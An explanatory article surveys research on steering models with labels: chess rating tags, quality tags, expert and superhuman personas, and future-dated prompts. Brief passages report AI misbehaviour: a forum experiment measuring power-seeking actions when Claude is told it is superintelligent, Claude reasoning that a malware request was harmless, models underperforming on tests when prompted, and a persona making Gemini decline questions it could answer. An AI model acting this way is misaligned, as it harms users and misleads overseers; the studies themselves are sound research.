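
Written labels can control style as well as strength. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess model to follow written descriptions of a playing style. One prompt raised the share of games in which the model castled queenside from 13% to 94%. But the games with descriptions all came from players rated at least 2200, so the model had little chance to learn how a request for weak play should change its moves.

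Badanin also trained separate copies of a model on the games of 14 top players. The original model was rated 1890 against a chess engine, and every copy stayed within 40 points of that. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games came closest to its player's style and lost the most strength, falling to 1850. So even training on thousands of a grandmaster's moves did not produce a grandmaster's strength, and a prompt that only names the grandmaster gives the model much less information.

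#### What a rating label changes inside a model

Labeling a player as weak may remove knowledge from a model's computation or only stop the model from using it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, a model that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 made a serious mistake when given the lowest rating label but chose the best move when given higher ones.

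Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts in the model's internal state, such as threats to particular pieces, were right about 96% of the time, and this hardly varied with the label. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the internal state into a choice of move, raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model evidently still had most of the knowledge needed for good play when it was playing like a novice.

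The Maia-2 experiment shows that a label can hide an ability. Revealing an ability that ordinary use leaves hidden is harder. The researchers chose positions that Maia-2 already solved with its highest label and trained the last layer to make the same moves, so the experiment was not designed to show the model playing better than its existing best. In the highest band, retraining raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 91.2%.

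A rating label can also change how deep in the network a move is computed. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) tests an eight-layer version of the newer Maia-3. Litman disabled small parts of the network one at a time to see which affected a move. As the label rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the parts that mattered for forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers. The label therefore does more than adjust the final choice. But the parts that mattered for blunders also shifted deeper, so greater depth does not by itself indicate better thinking.

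#### Reward and quality tags

Developers can create labels of this kind on purpose. Before training, they score each document or recorded attempt at a task and write the score at the top. When they use the model, they fill in a high score. For Allie, the score is the player's rating. For an agent that plays a video game, it could be the total reward the agent went on to earn.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a perfectly learned tag:

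p(text | high score) = p(text) × p(high score | text) / p(high score)

Prompting for a high score makes a text more probable to the extent that similar texts earned high scores, so it improves quality only if the scores measure quality well. One forum suggestion was to tag scientific papers with their citation counts, but that would favour any highly cited paper, including those famous for being wrong.

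The rule also shows why tags rarely produce exceptional work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attempt in a million is brilliant and one in a hundred, including every brilliant one, gets a high score. A high-score tag then makes a brilliant attempt 100 times as likely, but that is still only one in 10,000.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

A model can sometimes beat everyone it learned from, even without any label for their skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. They gave the models only the moves and results, not the players' ratings.

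The difference came from the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable option. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with its predicted probability. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move. With the temperature near zero, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not rise above its limit.

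For example, if three hypothetical players each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes, a model that copies their frequencies also finds the best move 60% of the time. Low temperature acts as a majority vote, and a model that always picks the most common move finds the best one every time because the mistakes are divided among several alternatives.

The researchers proved a matching limit for their simplified setting, the mixture formula with every author equally likely. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score is the average of the players' scores, so it cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature can raise the score above this limit if the players' errors differ enough to cancel out, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them make. The games in the 1500 dataset were less varied than those in the other two, which the researchers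 think is probably why the model trained on them failed to improve on its sources.

Most of the benefit came from a few positions. In games by the model limited to 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. The share of moves that matched a strong engine's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. These results look like those of a weak player who has stopped making some of the worst blunders. The researchers also describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

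Averaging can be combined with a label. One version of Allie, with its label fixed at 2500, always played its most probable move and performed at 2260 against players rated around 2500. That was 124 points better than the version that sampled its moves, but well below the version that searched.

### Labels outside the training range

Calling an author superhuman pushes the label past anything a real person in the data could have earned. Chess models make it easy to see what this means, because their labels are numbers. In Maia-3, described by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, the label for a rating *k* is a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000:

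e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 3000, about the human maximum, gives a blend of 40% weak and 60% strong. A user can also enter 4000, but the model learned from human games, so it was never trained on that rating. Its play might improve, stay the same or get much worse, depending on how the network extrapolates.

UniMaia's training data contained no ratings below 600, because Lichess did not allow them. When Siu and Istead entered ratings far below that, the model's play partly drifted back towards stronger moves, so it played better than the ratings implied. They suspect the influence of the strong chess network underneath, which they had left unchanged. Very high ratings might have a different effect, but this result makes it risky to assume that a trend will continue beyond the training data.

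The word "superintelligence" has a further disadvantage because, unlike a chess rating of 4000, which no player in the training games has, it appears in many training documents. Nearly all of them are speculation or fiction, so a model has learned quite well that this is what usually follows the word.

### What post-training changes

This applies most directly to base models. A post-trained model usually receives "you are a superintelligence" in a user's message or a developer's instructions, which it has been trained to follow. It therefore treats the sentence less as a clue about who wrote a document and more as a request to play a part. Its response then depends less on how often similar claims were true on the web than on how post-training taught it to respond to them. It might work harder, or it might only sound grander, and experiments with persona prompts are meant to test which. Hubinger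 and colleagues suggest that post-training can be seen as a form of conditioning, but are unsure whether that is the best way to understand models trained with reinforcement learning.

Instructing a model to do worse is easier than instructing it to do better. Jiao and colleagues cite several studies in which prompts or further training made models underperform on tests. A model can play a novice by leaving some of its skill unused, but to play a genius it needs skill that it was not already using, and post-training is meant to minimize such unused skill. The opening word "Okay" helped a base model but not its reasoning version, and claims about the author could well follow the same pattern.

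Reinforcement learning also removes the limit set by human authors. When training rewards correct answers or won games, a successful method becomes more probable even if no person has used it. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes an early demonstration in the board game Go, in which the AI company DeepMind compared a network trained on human games with one trained by reinforcement learning. The second made the stronger program by more than 500 rating points, and DeepMind described its performance as superhuman. The text notes that records of human games apparently lack superhuman moves, so a network that only imitates those games might never learn them.

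A language model trained this way on mathematics or programming could learn from practice to produce superhuman work in response to a plain request. A claim about the author might still help if it resembled the prompts used in that training. For example, if many training problems addressed the model as an expert mathematician, that phrase would have come before a lot of successful work, and it could then affect the output much as a usually accurate chess rating does.

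## Telling the model that it is an expert or superhuman

A persona prompt gives a model an identity, such as "you are a world-class physicist". AI companies recommend these prompts. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) note in *Playing Pretend* that Google's developer guide lists assigning a role as a best practice, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offer examples such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst" and "You are a world-class Python developer".

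People who say that persona prompts work may mean that the model gives more correct answers, or that it writes text readers prefer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) gives two examples that show the difference. In the first, a model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. An AI judge gave the draft 7 out of 10 without a persona and 9 with a writing expert's persona, when the model added a subject line and a list of points for the supervisor to comment on. In the second, a different model had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematics expert's persona, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but larger tests also give different results for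 accuracy and judged quality.

### Correct answers

Basil and colleagues tested the accuracy of six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with PhDs in the right field get about 65% of them right. The second was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a broader test. The researchers chose those subjects partly because models score lower on them, leaving more room to improve. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt because its answers vary between tries.

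Eight of the twelve prompts described a world-class expert in some field, and one had no persona. The other three described people who know little: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the prompt without a persona on any model. On MMLU-Pro, none did on five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with five of the expert personas. The engineering expert, for example, raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (error range 3.3 to 14.8).

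That gain doesn't seem dependable, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no gain from any expert persona. Only the young child persona significantly improved its score, adding 9.8 points on GPQA. There is no obvious reason why that persona would improve answers to physics questions, and a study with this many comparisons can produce a few large differences by chance.

Matching the expert to the question did not help either. Models told that they were physics experts did no better on physics questions than models given no persona. A mismatch could do harm. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of the 25 tries, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. The persona made it less willing to answer but did not change how much physics it knew.

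The baseline in this study already called the model "a very intelligent assistant" in its standing instructions. If mild praise helps, the baseline benefited from it too. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) used the more neutral "You are a helpful assistant" and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kassis works at K-Dense, a company that publishes 503 profiles describing how different kinds of scientists and engineers work. A typical profile is about 2,500 words long and opens with a sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician".

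On 4,488 questions from nine science tests, the matching profile scored 0.6 points below the baseline on average, with a margin of error from −1.5 to +0.2. The profile's opening sentence alone scored 0.5 points higher than the full profile, almost level with the baseline. A profile from an unrelated profession scored 0.3 points higher than the matching one. K-Dense presumably wanted its profiles to work, which makes this result more believable.

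Kassis also found that failed requests can produce a false positive. On one test, requests with the short baseline prompt often failed for technical reasons. On the first attempt, the model answered 54.0% of the questions correctly with the baseline prompt and 71.6% with the profile. A tester who counted failed requests as wrong answers could have reported a gain of almost 18 points. After Kassis repeated the failed requests, the scores were 71.4% and 72.2%. The unrelated profile prevented the failures about as well, so expertise did not explain the difference.

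Long persona profiles can also hurt performance on long tasks. Kassis gave agents 60 bioinformatics problems and limited their time and how much text they could process. Agents with the profile solved 46.7% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for the baseline. The software sent the profile again at every step, which used up the text allowance faster. In the only round for which Kassis reports these figures, agents that finished within the limits solved about 88% of their problems with or without the profile.

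#### Whether expert personas at least do no harm

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Personas* that a good model should show its competence without being told to, so an expert persona should at least not make its answers worse. They tested nine models on 27 tasks with more than 21,000 questions in total. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks.

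The results varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B did best. It never did significantly worse when the persona was tailored to the question, and one type of tailored persona improved it on 37% of the tasks. Gemma-2-27b, when given very specialised expert personas, got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many.

A model produced the tailored personas by reading each question and naming a suitable expert at one of three levels of specialisation, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation. Across all nine models, the two more specialised types significantly raised accuracy, while fixed personas such as "expert in math" did not. This is the best evidence that an expert persona can improve accuracy, but the improvement may have come from naming the topic rather than from claiming expertise. A persona such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function"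 also indicates what the question is about, and none of the prompts in the study named the topic without claiming expertise.

The researchers also tried personas that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". For each task, they compared the worst result among the twelve names or six colours with the result without a persona. The difference was significant on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and was usually a loss. The largest losses were close to 30 points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the effect of a typical name, but the average effect of names and colours was also significantly negative. So if a persona lowers accuracy, a tester can't assume that the model responded to the persona's meaning.

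Hu and colleagues tested smaller models and found more consistent harm. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a persona makes a model focus on following instructions, which makes it worse at recalling facts. Consistent with this, longer personas did more damage, and the models most heavily trained to follow standing instructions generally lost the most accuracy.

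Some of the losses look too large for that explanation. With expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 68.4% to 46.3% overall, and from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social sciences. MMLU questions have four options, so even a model with no knowledge could score about 25% by guessing. The persona seems more likely to have disrupted how the model gave its answers, perhaps by making it repeat one letter or reply in a form that the scoring missed. The same model averaged 49.1% across all the personas tested, whether or not they suited the question, so claiming the right expertise was probably not the main problem.

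These models have around 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the effect may be weaker in larger ones. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) tested personas based on personality traits in models of one family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The personas affected reasoning test results most at 7 billion parameters, and at 14 billion the effect was close to random noise. If expert personas follow the same pattern, Hu and colleagues tested them near the size where they have the most effect.

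### Forecasts

The answers to exam questions may appear in the training data. To avoid this, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used 100 yes-or-no questions about events that were settled only in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year.

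The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The four models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

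Each model answered the questions under a prompt that simply asked for a probability and under 37 variations of that prompt. One variation gave the model the persona of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events. This persona changed the Brier score by −0.001, with a margin of error of about 0.01 in either direction. The study therefore detected no improvement, but it could have missed a small one, though probably not a large one.

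The persona made the forecasts more confident but not noticeably more accurate. They averaged 17.1 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request.

Two prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. Telling the model to use Bayesian reasoning, a method of revising a probability as evidence comes in, raised the Brier score by 0.030. Telling it to propose, evaluate and select forecasts raised the score by 0.033. Either increase would erase most of the models' advantage over always answering 50%. These two prompts also produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, so overconfidence may be part of the reason.

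The most promising prompts, which asked how often similar events had happened, improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014. The improvement was statistically significant in a simple analysis but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and models. Offering the model a tip or telling it that the stakes were high did not help.

A second study added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and a longer superforecaster persona. The longer persona changed the score by −0.002, so telling these models that they were experts did not improve their forecasts. A five-step procedure that real superforecasters had written for language models made the forecasts worse by 0.023.

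### Text that judges prefer

A persona seems to help more with writing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Every prompt in this part of their study presented the task as a competition whose winning text would lead a sponsor to fund healthcare at a children's hospital. In one experiment, the prompt ended with either "You are a world-class essayist" or "You are a skilled essayist", with the job changed to suit the task.

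The judges were three other models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. They saw the task and the two texts, but not the role or the prize. They judged each pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. They could call a tie. The majority verdict decided each pair, and the researchers left ties out of the win rates.

A second experiment tested effort directly by comparing the standard prompt with one that also stressed how important the competition was and how well the model had to perform. The results of both were as follows.

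| Task | "World-class" preferred to "skilled" | Appeal for effort preferred to no appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 74.4% | 84.0% |
| Grant abstracts | 60.8% | 80.6% |
| Incident reports | 55.1% | 80.7% |
| Translations | 54.4% | 61.8% |
| All four | 61.2% | 76.8% |

"World-class" had a clear effect on essays and a smaller one on grant abstracts. For incident reports and translations, the margin of error includes 50%, so it may have had no effect. Only 10 of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear gain from "world-class", while 25 showed a clear gain from the appeal for effort.

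The win rates leave out ties, so they can make an effect look bigger than it is. In another part of the study, 54% of the pairs were ties. If ties were as common here, the text written with "world-class" in the prompt would have been better in about 28 pairs out of 100, worse in about 18, and tied in 54.

The experiment also had no version without a role, so we can't tell whether "world-class" improved the writing or "skilled" held it back by suggesting that competent work was enough.

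When Zhou and Ackerman compared the texts from the role experiment, they found only one feature that had clearly shifted in a direction the judges liked. Essays by the "world-class" writer had about seven more rare words per thousand. They think the role worked through many small changes in the same direction. Most of the features they measured leaned towards "world-class" in the essays and grant abstracts, but only half did in the incident reports and translations, which is what chance would produce.

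A judge's preference doesn't show that a text is correct. The essay judges had instructions to consider only "clarity, coherence, specificity, argumentative strength", so a well-written false claim could win. Comparing two texts also doesn't measure either against an outside standard, so the "world-class" essay could win every time and still be worse than a good student's. Since the judges were language models, they may have favored rare words more than human readers would.

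Expert personas do not always improve scores from model judges either. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a model judge marks out of 10. Their long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including gains of 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but lowered coding by 0.65. Matching the expert to each category gave three ordinary chat models little overall benefit. One model's average rose from 7.23 to 7.46, another's stayed almost the same at 7.53, and the third's fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

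#### Asking for effort

The appeal for effort, which did not include any description of who the model was, made incident reports about 66 words longer and essays about 17 words longer. It also improved them in ways that length does not explain, such as deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete plans for preventing the next incident. These models evidently could write better than they did with the standard prompt.

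Promised rewards did not have this effect. Zhou and Ackerman found out which outcomes each model said it preferred, then offered them as prizes. Texts written for a preferred prize beat texts written for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

It is less certain whether an appeal of this kind also makes answers more correct. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave GPT-5.5 three problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. They wrote each problem in nine styles, ran each version nine times, and scored the programs out of 100 under the contest's rules. In one style, they told the model that it was competing against other AI solvers to produce the strongest solution. This style had a median score of 80 on the first problem, while the other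 eight each had a median of 65. It also had the highest average on the second problem, but on the third its median was the same as that of most other styles.

After correction for multiple tests, prompt style had a significant effect only on the first problem. GPT-5.5 also wrote only one prompt per style for each problem, so the versions differed in more than the mention of a competition. Still, the contest gives partial credit for weaker solutions, so a model can submit a valid solution that is worse than the best it could produce. Asking for the strongest solution could plausibly help there in a way that it could not on a multiple-choice question, where the same answer has no better version.

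### Why ignorance is easier to prompt than expertise

If a model can play a novice just by not using all its skill, but needs skill it lacks to play an expert, personas that describe ignorance should lower accuracy more reliably than expert personas raise it.

Basil and colleagues found mostly similar results. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of their six models, and the researchers found that more ignorant personas did more harm. Expert personas helped only one model, on one of the two tests. The tests probably left room for improvement, because the researchers had picked subjects in which models score lower. In the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the largest Llama and Gemma models often did better with more educated personas, and worse as an "uneducated" person than as someone with a degree. The smaller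 versions mostly did not show this pattern, so a model may need to be fairly capable to imitate someone less capable.

However, giving a model a low-performing persona does not always lower its performance. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) told models to solve mathematics problems as a low-performing person would. Most models lost accuracy, by varying amounts, but the reasoning model o1 stayed at 99.0%. Training that rewards correct answers may make it hard for a model to give wrong ones on request. That can't be the whole explanation, since o4-mini, a later reasoning model from the same company, did worse with all three low-knowledge personas that Basil and colleagues tried.

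Some personas also have the opposite of the expected effect. The young child persona improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance. Learn Prompting, a website that teaches people to write prompts, tested twelve roles with GPT-4-turbo on 2,000 MMLU questions. It reports that the role of a "terrible, dumb, stupid, and idiotic person" did better than that of "a genius-level Ivy League professor". Two worked examples with step-by-step reasoning did better than every role.

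Some of the harm from low-knowledge personas may come simply from the extra text in the prompt, since irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour can lower accuracy too. But the toddler persona tends to do more harm than the layperson persona, which would not happen if the extra text were the only cause.

The same explanation predicts that a prompt can raise performance when the model does less than it could by default. The writing experiments fit this well, because models can vary the length and detail of an essay, and an appeal for effort changes both. Zhou and Ackerman also offered the models prizes that would fund harmful causes. Texts written for those prizes beat texts written for no stated cause 40.5% of the time, a smaller shift than the appeal for effort produced in the other direction. Neither prompt asked for bad writing, so this does not directly compare lowering quality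 with raising it, but it shows that lowering quality is not always easier.

### The words "superhuman" and "superintelligent"

No published test appears to compare "you are superhuman" with an expert persona and a plain prompt on the same questions. Learn Prompting's "genius" is the closest claim whose effect on accuracy has been tested, and it did not help.

The closest experiment to telling a model that it is superhuman is in the forum post *Do self-perceived superintelligent LLMs exhibit misalignment?*, which measured harmful and power-seeking actions rather than capability. In this project of about four days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played 30 text adventure games, each with three versions of the instructions. The first gave only the task, the second called Claude superintelligent, and the third went further and mentioned its "limitless cognitive power". Claude took slightly more of these actions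 with the second and third versions, but it played each game only once per version and the differences were not significant.

In a second experiment, the author sent Claude 400 harmful requests, such as one for a script to exploit weaknesses in software. Claude refused more often when the instructions said that it was more intelligent than the best human experts in every field. The author read almost a hundred of the responses and found no clear reason. In one response under the ordinary instructions, Claude reasoned that it was not capable of writing working malware, so agreeing to the request would do no harm. A model that accepts that it is superintelligent can't use that argument, which may explain the difference.

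In a comment under the post, another user described informal experiments with prompts telling the model that the year was 2028, that it was called something like "Claude 6", and that it was superhuman in every respect. The user had not tested whether such prompts change scores on tests like GPQA and strongly doubted that the result would be interesting, but thought that somebody probably should check.

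The studies of expert personas support that doubt, at least for exam questions. The mixture-of-authors formula also implies that "superhuman" should be a weaker clue than "expert", since no superhuman author wrote any of the training text. The best-supported accuracy gains came from personas tailored to the question, and none of these studies shows that accuracy rises with more praise.

But these studies can't rule out every benefit. Most of them used questions that people have already answered and that a model answers in a single reply. A multiple-choice test would not show whether the word "superhuman" makes a model work longer on an open problem or attempt one it would otherwise decline. Most of the models tested were small or are now old, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026.

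## Asking for an article from the future

A prompt can include a text's date as well as its author. Suppose a user gives a base model the heading of a research post, with the name of a real forum and a date in 2050, and lets it write the rest. If the model continued the post as a researcher in 2050 would, the user could read results decades before anyone had worked them out. Hubinger and colleagues discussed this idea using the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. They wrote that such a prompt could "pull forward insights from the future", but doubted that the models of the time could do it.

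A future date has one advantage over the word "superhuman" in a prompt. Training text contains research from many different years, so a model can learn how a field changes from one decade to the next, and it might be able to extend the pattern.

For the prompt to work, the model has to treat the date as real and not as a sign that somebody is writing fiction. Otherwise, the user gets a present-day essay dated 2050. The model also has to predict how the field develops up to 2050, including discoveries that nobody has made yet. If it predicts badly, the article may describe progress that never happens. Finally, it has to predict what an author who knew of those discoveries would write, in enough detail for a reader to use them. Even a good prediction of an article might mention a breakthrough without explaining it, as many real articles do.

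Predicting the field is the hardest part of writing an article from the future, since a model has to find a proof from 2050 before it can write it out. The model has much less to do when the prompt asks only for a forecast, as in an experiment on the Academy Awards and inflation.

### Whether models accept the date

Hubinger and colleagues tried two related prompts on GPT-3.5, a post-trained OpenAI model, at temperature zero and reported their first attempt with each. When the prompt was only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model began "Unfortunately, there is no single solution" and explained why the problem is complex. That is a sensible prediction, because a real article with that title would probably not have contained a solution either.

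Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. This time the model wrote that the report "presents a full solution" and listed its contents, including "a set of principles and strategies", but the printed passage doesn't describe any of those principles. Hubinger and colleagues accept that they elicited an article claiming to solve the problem, which may not be the model's best attempt at solving it. The label changed what the model said the article would deliver, but the example gives no evidence that it improved the ideas.

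Their paper once included another example, with a future date in place of the ARC label. They removed it after further tests convinced them that the effect "wasn't clearly real".

In those tests, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 excerpts from newspaper articles with various dates and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing obvious in the text pointed to a particular year. But it was inconsistent, and could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted articles with obviously wrong dates, such as one about snowy weather in New York dated July and one about success in the midterm elections dated to a year that had none. Such answers make it hard to tell what the model was responding to, and the researchers only "weakly believe" that it treated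 text about the future as fiction.

When researchers explicitly asked GPT-3.5 for text from the future, it still tended to use "today" to mean its own present. Their best guess was that models of the time mostly wrote what a present-day web page claiming to come from the future would say, rather than predicting the future. In the mixture of possible authors, nearly all the weight goes to people pretending to write from the future. One forum critic searched LessWrong for a post written as if from the future, and the first result was a writing game called "Wikipedia Articles from the Future".

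A model could reasonably conclude that it might see a document written after its original training cutoff, because its training data covers many years and developers sometimes train an existing model further on newer text. Hubinger and colleagues make both points, and say that settling the matter would require good tools for examining a model's internal workings.

#### A newer test using verb tenses

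A model's use of verb tense also gives evidence of what year it treats as the present. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models phrases such as "In 2035 there" and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They took the model's implied current year to be the first year for which the present and future forms were more probable. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of only 0.85 years.

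The researchers then told post-trained models what year it was, using every year from 1900 to 2250. One small model, a version of OLMo2-1B trained to use such a statement, gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked for the date, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told that it was 2058, it gave that year as the date but used tenses that implied 2030.

Newer models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-9B always gave the stated year when asked, but its verb tenses matched that year 1.1% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-27B did best, at 53.3%. Further training did not reliably help. After van Adrichem and colleagues trained a model on conversations with every year moved forward by 200, it gave the year as 2223, but its tenses implied 2022.

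These results fit the earlier observation about the word "today". A post-trained model can accept a date as an instruction without changing the rest of its language to match. But verb tense is a narrow measure. A model that gets its tenses wrong could still produce good ideas about the future of a field. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

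Recent models do fairly well with dates in the past. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, Kimi K3 had a dating error of 6.6 years and Gemini 3.7 Flash 14.9 years, compared with 105 years for Qwen2.5 7B, an older and much smaller model. But training data includes plenty of text from 1900 and none from 2050. Nobody seems to have published a test that compares giving a leading 2026 model a research heading dated 2050 with plainly requesting the same research. A post-trained model would probably treat the heading as a writing assignment.

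### Making a future date believable

Anyone can type "2050" at the top of a page, so the date is weak evidence that the page was written then. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers attach metadata to every training document, giving its true date and web address in a marked field that the document's author can't control. If the metadata is always correct in training, the model has little reason to treat a future date there as fiction. To request an article from the future, the user would enter 2050 and the address of the Alignment Forum in that field.

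They would put these fields at random points in the text, so a user could also insert an empty field at the end of an article and see which date the model assigns the highest probability. If the model fills in 2023 after writing an article meant to be from 2050, it was probably not predicting the future.

A model might still allow for errors in the metadata, so developers would have to keep false dates out of training and make that policy obvious. Using a false date in a prompt after training should do no harm as long as such prompts stay out of the training data.

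Developers could also train the model on documents in order of date. The model would then always be predicting text newer than any it had seen, so predicting what comes after the last document would be a familiar task. But it would mostly practice predicting text written very soon after the latest document it had seen, which may not prepare it to predict research from decades later.

The last remedy needs no special training. The user adds observations that would be unlikely if the article were a joke or a story. For a textbook that solves the alignment problem, the prompt could show the book available online on several days, none of them April 1, along with technical reviews, reports from reliable newspapers, and signed statements from researchers that the solution is valid. But as with the Smith and Jones prompt, a novelist could invent most of these details.

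Adding too many such details can also backfire, because if the observations are unlikely enough, the best explanation for them is that somebody is writing a prompt for a language model. A good predictor might then continue with more of the prompt instead of the textbook. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can hide this from a capable model, because some real-world facts are much easier to check than to fake. They would prefer a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if its contents were true, but they are unsure how to train one reliably.

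### Models trained with dates

Developers have shown that training with metadata is practical. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting the web address before each document for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. Training with metadata may make models worse at working out what kind of document they are reading when the prompt is short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this in experiments with artificial languages, but with longer prompts the disadvantage disappeared and the models trained with metadata did better on downstream tasks.

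Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, tested date labels directly. They took a model that fills in missing words and trained it further on American English from 1990 to 2019, with the year marked on every text. When they asked it to complete "President ___ made a speech today", it chose Obama whatever the year. Bayes' rule shows where the date can get lost:

P(word | sentence, year) = P(word | sentence) × P(year | word, sentence) / P(year | sentence)

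The first factor on the right is how well the word fits the sentence regardless of the year. The model was originally trained without dates, and its general preference for "Obama" outweighed what it had since learned about years. When Duderstadt and Helm replaced that factor with equal weights for the four most likely names, the model matched each president to the right years. So the model had learned the dates, but giving it a year was not enough to make it use them.

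This method can't reach 2050, because the model has one label for each of the 30 years in its data and none for later years. The internal representations of those labels form a curve in chronological order, which might be extended to later years. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this would work. It examined the numerical representations that several other models assign to dates and dated speeches. These representations ordered dates well between known examples, but did not reliably extend to dates beyond them.

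Dates are more useful for removing knowledge than for adding it. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024 and combined their predictions. For a question dated 2018, the system switches off every model whose slice ends later. This cut errors from future knowledge by up to 15%. Answering as if from 2050 would require a model trained on text from that period, which does not exist yet.

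An older experiment did try to predict research papers. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, trained versions of GPT-2 on abstracts about language technology from 2003 to 2019, tuned the settings on those from 2020, and tested the models on those from 2021. They added a component that tracked how each word's use had changed over the years and raised or lowered that word's probability to match the trend.

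This helped. The best version had a perplexity of 19.8 on the 2021 abstracts, compared with 21.1 for the best ordinary model, which had been trained only on the most recent years. Human evaluators rated the generated abstracts' topics, problems and methods, and whether each was new. The best version averaged 63%, compared with 46% for an ordinary model trained on all the earlier abstracts, but both scored 17% on whether the problem was new.

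One of the generated abstracts proposes a way to find names in text and reports that it beats existing methods "by a large margin", but nobody had run that experiment. The model had partly predicted the topics of papers that researchers would write a year or two later, which is far easier than predicting their results.

### Models that know nothing after a certain year

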